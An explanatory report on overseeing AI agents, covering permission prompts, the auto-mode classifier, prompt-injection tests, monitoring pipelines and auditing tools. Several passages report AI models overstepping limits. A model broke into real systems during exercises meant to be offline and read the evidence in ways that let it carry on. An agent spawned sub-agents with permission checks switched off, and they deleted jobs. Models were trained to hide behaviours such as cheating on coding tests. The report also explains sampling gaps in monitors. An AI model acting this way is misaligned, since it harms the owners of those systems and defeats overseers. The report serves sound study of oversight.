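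Human detection also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more, while the classifier's did not. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who approve everything immediately also get through more prompts. Unless the planted command appeared at a random point, some of the drop could reflect which testers reached their fiftieth prompt. Comparing early and late planted commands among testers who worked at similar speeds would help to separate the two explanations.

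Even 17 per cent is low. Most testers approved the dangerous command after seeing only a few prompts, so fatigue within a session can't be the main problem. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, found the commands hard to read, or assumed the study's environment was safe.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found people much more willing to refuse permission. Her 113 participants, who didn't work in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these excessive actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions that the tasks required.

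Yan's participants had nothing to do but answer 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write code. The flight-simulator experiments that Parasuraman and Riley described had shown a similar contrast.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't help Yan's participants catch more of the actions that went too far. In another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts, though with groups of 44 and 34 people the difference could easily be due to chance. Sending people only the doubtful cases saves time but doesn't guarantee better decisions.

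A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and for 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which put off the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan had recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

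### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

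But users weren't assigned to modes at random. Some developers switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous, and Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. Serious accidents could therefore be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval is better at preventing them.

The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 in auto mode. The same percentages would then give about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would have slightly more. Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged each kind. Auto mode sessions may also have been longer, which would have given their agents more chances to do harm and made the comparison unfair to auto mode.

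Anthropic could get a firmer answer by randomly assigning consenting users a starting mode and counting serious accidents per thousand hours of similar work.

### Tests by other organisations

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an early version of auto mode a much harder test. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were vague, such as how much the agent could delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of the ones that went too far.

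Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. When agents lacked the usual tool for deleting something, they often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the good ones.

The classifier's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how obvious the danger is.

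| Test | Run by | Dangerous or overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 17% |
| Vague requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. They also tested auto mode in April, and Anthropic has since changed it to check, for instance, whether code is going to a public or a private destination. The researchers didn't measure how often people would have refused the same actions, so their test can't show that manual approval would have worked better.

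Other outside tests came through Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it hadn't merely patched the examples it received.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded, on average, against the latest Claude models with neither permission prompts nor the classifier.

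The same evaluation included OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent replaces the user's approval when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI, the actions reviewed include requests for network access and edits outside the permitted folders. Routine actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83 per cent of attacks succeeded with this reviewer, compared with 19.03 per cent when Codex had full access. OpenAI has since released a new version.

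Independent researchers don't always test the product that customers use. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), for example, ran the official Claude Code program with a GPT model as the classifier, so its results may not apply to Anthropic's classifier.

### How auto mode became the usual setting

Auto mode was at first optional, and users had to choose it. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that on 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the classifier's computing costs. Users who had fixed a different default kept it, and others who had chosen one might be asked once whether to switch. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for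 individual and team plans in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

Some customers wanted something like auto mode before it was available. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who had begun building his own version, which approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. His colleagues hated the prompts, but the company thought skipping them altogether was too dangerous. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, managers made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

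Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anthropic also says business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. Early adopters may already have been the heaviest users of agents, so auto mode may not have caused all of that gain.

Auto mode has much greater internal complexity than a permission prompt but much lower operating complexity. Permission prompts, which require a human check, lost users because they added work. Auto mode automated the check, which removed that work, and it spread. This fits Kirlik's model. Metering was also complex internally, but it gave controllers more to do.

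Auto mode's adoption is harder to compare with that of the FAA's metering because auto mode is the default, so its users include people who have never thought about permissions. Anthropic hasn't said how many people switch back, or how many had chosen auto mode before August. The FAA left the use of metering largely to each facility, so it had to persuade people to use it.

A company could test whether the saving in work or the default setting has more influence on which mode people use. It would start half its new users in manual mode and half in auto mode, and make it equally easy to switch. If most of the manual group moved to auto mode within a few weeks, the saving in work would probably be the main influence. If both groups stayed in the mode they started in, it would probably be the default.

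Auto mode wasn't originally intended for people who carefully approve every action by hand, and Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for them in its post on the design. Anthropic later made it the default for them too, because its tests suggested that there were few of them. The evidence for extending the default to the other apps in October is weaker, because the published figures come from Claude Code. Yan's participants, who resemble ordinary users of those apps more closely than professional testers do, refused most of the actions that went too far.

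### What is lost when the person leaves the decision

A user knows what they meant by a vague request, but the classifier has only what they typed. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" while two jobs are running, they can tell at once whether it has picked the right one. Anthropic tries to compensate by having the classifier treat anything the user didn't clearly request as unauthorised, but its most common mistake is still treating an action as authorised when the user hadn't consented to it.

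Some unwanted actions aren't dangerous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Another interviewee got files he hadn't asked for. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, so a user who wants to prevent this has to watch the agent or inspect the results. Code review may catch unwanted edits later if someone reads the change closely.

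Users also learn about an agent by seeing what it tries to do. Participants in the study by Salerno and colleagues based their understanding mainly on what they could observe, and one said he no longer knew what the agent was doing once he bypassed the prompts. Nearly 58 per cent of those surveyed wanted a permanent record of the agent's activity. A record would preserve the information, but users would have to read it to learn what the agent had done.

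The loss of understanding matters most when the decision returns to the user. After three blocks in a row, the user has to judge a command from a task they may not have followed for hours, and the agent is probably having trouble with it. Signallers who had to take over from automatic route setting when a platform closed faced a similar problem, but it was milder because they had been watching the trains.

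A shared classifier also makes the same mistakes for everyone, whereas careless users approve different things on different days. An attacker who finds a command that the classifier reliably allows could use it against many customers at once. If someone discovers the gap, Anthropic can fix it for all of them together.

How much protection a user gives up depends on how carefully they had been reading the prompts. Most of Anthropic's testers would have given up almost nothing. Some experienced users still approve actions themselves, but only where they think it matters. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live systems, because "you’re still responsible for what happens". The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval before the agent comments on a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner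 Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

This selective approach takes far less attention than answering every prompt, but the user has to recognise risky work before it starts. It also requires setup. Anthropic lets organisations list the code repositories and web services they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine work. Someone has to write that list and keep it accurate, much as a nurse has to set the limits on a heart-rate alarm. If the list is too narrow, the classifier keeps blocking the agent, and if it's too broad, the classifier may allow the agent to send data somewhere it shouldn't.

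## Monitoring and auditing tools for AI agents

Auto mode decides whether an agent may act, but someone may still need to check afterwards what the agent did and whether it caused harm. AI companies use automated monitors for this, which check an agent's actions or reasoning and flag anything suspicious for staff. People can also read the record of an agent's steps, or use auditing tools to look for hidden tendencies in its underlying model. Somebody has to interpret the evidence these tools produce, rather than just answer yes or no as with a permission prompt.

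### From a flag to a decision

AI companies use agents for their own work as well as selling them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 describes how the company monitors its own agents. The table traces one flag through that monitoring system, as summarised in the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

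| Step | Who or what does it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to read | Software | Samples internal traffic, from all of some kinds to 0.02 per cent of others |
| Raise a flag | An AI model | Reads what the agent wrote and, for some traffic, what it was responding to |
| Filter the flags | A second automated stage | Removes likely false alarms |
| Review | Researchers | Read about 50 agent runs a week |
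| Decide | Staff | Work out what happened, whether it did harm and what to change |

The summary doesn't report how many hours this review takes or how often reviewers act on a flag. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers study these runs closely or check them as carelessly as many people answer permission prompts.

People have so few runs to read only because software discards nearly everything first, some of it before any model has reviewed it. Anthropic's more thorough monitor samples 25 per cent of the consequential actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at the lower rate. If a harmful run contains one revealing request, the chance of sampling it at that rate is one in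 500. If it contains 100 and the software samples each independently, the chance of catching at least one is about 18 per cent.

Some agents weren't monitored at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to launch more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

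Flags can also fail to reach a reviewer. For eleven months, a setting on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback switched off both the filters for dangerous biology and the logging of what they would have caught. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody could find the suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. This happened with contractors' chats rather than agents' work, but the same fault in an agent monitor would leave reviewers with an empty queue and no sign that flags were missing.

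Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live monitor, a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The reviewer can then study the stopped agent instead of trying to keep up with it as it runs. A false alarm is more disruptive than in auto mode because it ends the task.

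### Working out what the agent did

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company had found three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

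Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, and the same outside company had built all the exercises involved. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour could be harder to find.

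Once the runs had been found, Anthropic still had to explain them. In its first report, it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Staff later tested that explanation by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with the evidence edited. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in ways that let it continue, and conceded that the company had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

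The same reasoning also misled Anthropic's new offline monitors. When Anthropic tested them on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk. Auto mode's classifier, which does not receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested. Hiding the reasoning prevents it from misleading a monitor but also removes evidence about the agent's intent. A human reviewer must likewise decide how much of the reasoning to believe.

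OpenAI found that checking actions one at a time wasn't enough. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, it saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed, and it paused access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company restored limited access after it added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control. Such a monitor has to assess, in OpenAI's words, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Anyone who checks the monitor's answer also has to follow the sequence, which takes much longer than reading one command.

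### Reviewers' attention as a limited resource

A company could respond to missed incidents by flagging more actions for human review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Turan (2026) modelled when this makes oversight worse. He assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge, and classed 83 as actions that should require approval or be blocked. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, allowed those that scored below a threshold, and sent the rest to a reviewer.

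Turan first assumed a reviewer who never tires. The penalty was 50 points for allowing an action that should have been blocked and one point for sending the reviewer a safe action. Under this scoring, sending the reviewer almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

He then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Beyond that capacity, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60 per cent chance after 45 reviews and a 20 per cent chance after 65.

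| Capacity (reviews) | Best share of actions to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulated reviewer did best when the guard didn't send it every action, even though a few of the actions held back were dangerous. If a guard sends too many, an attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer could handle 25 actions and the guard sent it 88 per cent of routine ones, a harmful action that followed 50 harmless ones got through 40 per cent of the time. When the guard sent 26 per cent, no harmful action got through until there were about 100 harmless ones.

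Turan says this follows from his assumption about fatigue, which he didn't measure in people. He credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to an earlier system called FALCON. His simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break. The testers in Anthropic's permission study caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, so the simulation probably overstates how well people review. Their catch rate did fall later, as in the model, but the best share to send for human review depends on how fast the rate falls and how soon a rest restores it. This table is therefore not enough to justify setting a real threshold at 64 per cent.

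Reviewers may also disagree about which flags were worth raising. Turan had three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, judge the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did, but if they disagree at all, a monitor's precision depends partly on who reviews its flags. This wasn't much of a problem for alarms that detect engine failure.

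### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the non-profit research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) examined what it takes to check an agent's work closely. They drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary research tasks. The scientists ran each agent under set conditions, then examined its results, logs and mistakes.

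In one task, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Its results fell within the permitted margin of error, so they would have passed a check of the output. But when the team went through its steps, they found that it had used one fly to stand for the whole group. Suppose five flies move at average speeds of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres a second. An agent that uses only the middle fly gets the correct answer of 10, but on another video it could pick the slowest fly and get 8.

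To audit finished work in this way, a person has to know how the analysis should be done and then reconstruct how the agent did it. That reconstruction can take a long time even for trivial tasks. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Reading fifty such logs a week would take 25 hours. The Anthropic runs that went wrong each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so their records were presumably far longer.

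An agent could summarise its own steps, but Passi and Singh warn that these summaries are often incomplete or wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends comparing them with the raw log of actions. Software could do some of that comparison, so a person would have to read only the passages where the two differ.

Monitoring an agent while it works adds time pressure, since the plan may change before the user has understood it. Passi and Singh argue for showing a few signs that something has gone wrong instead of everything the agent does. Ryo, the laboratory project's lead researcher, showed them an example from a task about walking flies, in which he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, the analysis has already gone wrong. An expert can check this in a moment, much as a doctor could quickly verify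 a TREWS alert that came only after visible signs of organ damage.

The plot doesn't reveal every fault. Python numbers the first item in a list zero, while MATLAB numbers it one. An agent that moves data between the two programming languages without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible, so a user who relies on a quick check needs to know which mistakes it can't catch. The example is also only indirect evidence about live monitoring, because the team didn't watch its agents continuously as they worked.

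In steering, the third kind of oversight, users limit what the agent can reach and explain how to do the task before it starts. The team argued about how much to explain. A short prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a long one added steps, file formats and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

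Ordinary users have to write the agent's instructions, though they don't have to worry about making a test too easy. If a scientist can analyze a video by hand in two hours, she saves no time with an agent when writing the instructions and checking the result each take an hour. If she has fifty similar videos, she can reuse the instructions, and whether the agent is worth using depends on how long she spends checking each analysis.

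Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires users to know enough about what the agent can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. They say that builders concentrate on intervention because adding a confirmation button is easier than producing a usable account of what an agent has done, a criticism that fits permission prompts.

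The fieldwork shows how mistakes escape notice, but not how often they do or whether scientists keep up the checks when they have a paper to finish. This team's job was to examine the agents, whereas for most users checking is extra work on top of the task they wanted done. Passi and Singh have no figures on how many of those users check.

### Auditing tools that went unused

An auditing tool helps an investigator look for behaviour that a model hides. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess when asked. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra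 tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, writing its own inputs | about 35% |
| Text completion, with another model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

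Text completion makes the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which can reveal things it has learned to conceal. The auditor never used the basic version in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The improved version gave the auditor many examples at once, after at most a short hint about what to look for. It was more complex internally but easier to operate, and the success rate rose by 23 percentage points.

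That looks like an effect of the effort needed to engage with the tool, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the second model may also have written better inputs than the auditor would have. Tool outputs didn't count towards the limit on how much the auditor could write, so the length of the results is unlikely to have discouraged it from using the tool. It may have failed to recognize what the tool was useful for, which would be closer to the appraisal errors that Beck and colleagues described.

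Other tools did harm because the auditor relied on them. When it read Petri's summaries, the auditor questioned the model about a third as often as when it had chat alone. It found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found another, excessive concern for animal welfare, in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

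Tools that read a model's internal activity had mixed results. One identified features about regulation and government, which helped the auditor discover a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. With another model, the same tool identified features about programming competitions, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. On the models trained hardest to conceal their behavior, the auditor did worse on average with the internal tools than with chat alone.

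These are failures by an AI auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger AI auditors to use tools better. There is much less evidence about human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden objective, but that success rate doesn't show which tools the teams tried or abandoned. There seems to be no public count of how often professional auditors use the tools available to them, so it is unknown whether people neglect these tools as the AI auditor did.

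### When the law requires a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many in hiring, lending and policing. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Under another article, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. They would usually not apply to a coding agent that a company uses on its own software.

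Companies must now have an overseer for the systems the law covers, but that requirement doesn't reduce the work of overseeing. An overseer with too many cases to read will probably review them in name only, as happens with compulsory hospital alerts. Article 14's design requirements could help more, because a system whose output is easier to interpret takes less effort to oversee properly.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces privacy rules within the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls human oversight meaningful if the person's involvement improves the system's decisions, and not if it is only a procedural formality. The document isn't a legal interpretation, so a company could fall short of this standard without necessarily breaking the law.

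Oversight can become a formality when the person accepts whatever the system recommends. The EDPS cites police in Durham, England, who used a tool to assess suspects' risk of reoffending and often followed it, though the decision was theirs. A study of 27 radiologists is stronger evidence, because the Durham tool may often have been right. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The EDPS says that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

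Overseers may also lack the power to change anything. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group couldn't alter how the algorithm was applied, so more time or a clearer display wouldn't have helped its members. The EDPS adds that people who have the authority may be afraid to use it in case the system turns out to be right.

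*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tests that could show whether reviewers are still paying attention. An organisation can count how often reviewers disagree with an agent, and can plant errors to see whether they catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers disagree less often but still catch the planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If they disagree less often and also miss more of the planted errors, they have probably stopped reading closely. Planted errors also use up reviewers' attention. Five a week would take a tenth of the time of a team that reads 50 runs a week.

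*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer whose manager counts closed cases can meet the target fastest by approving everything, and a better monitoring tool wouldn't remove that incentive.
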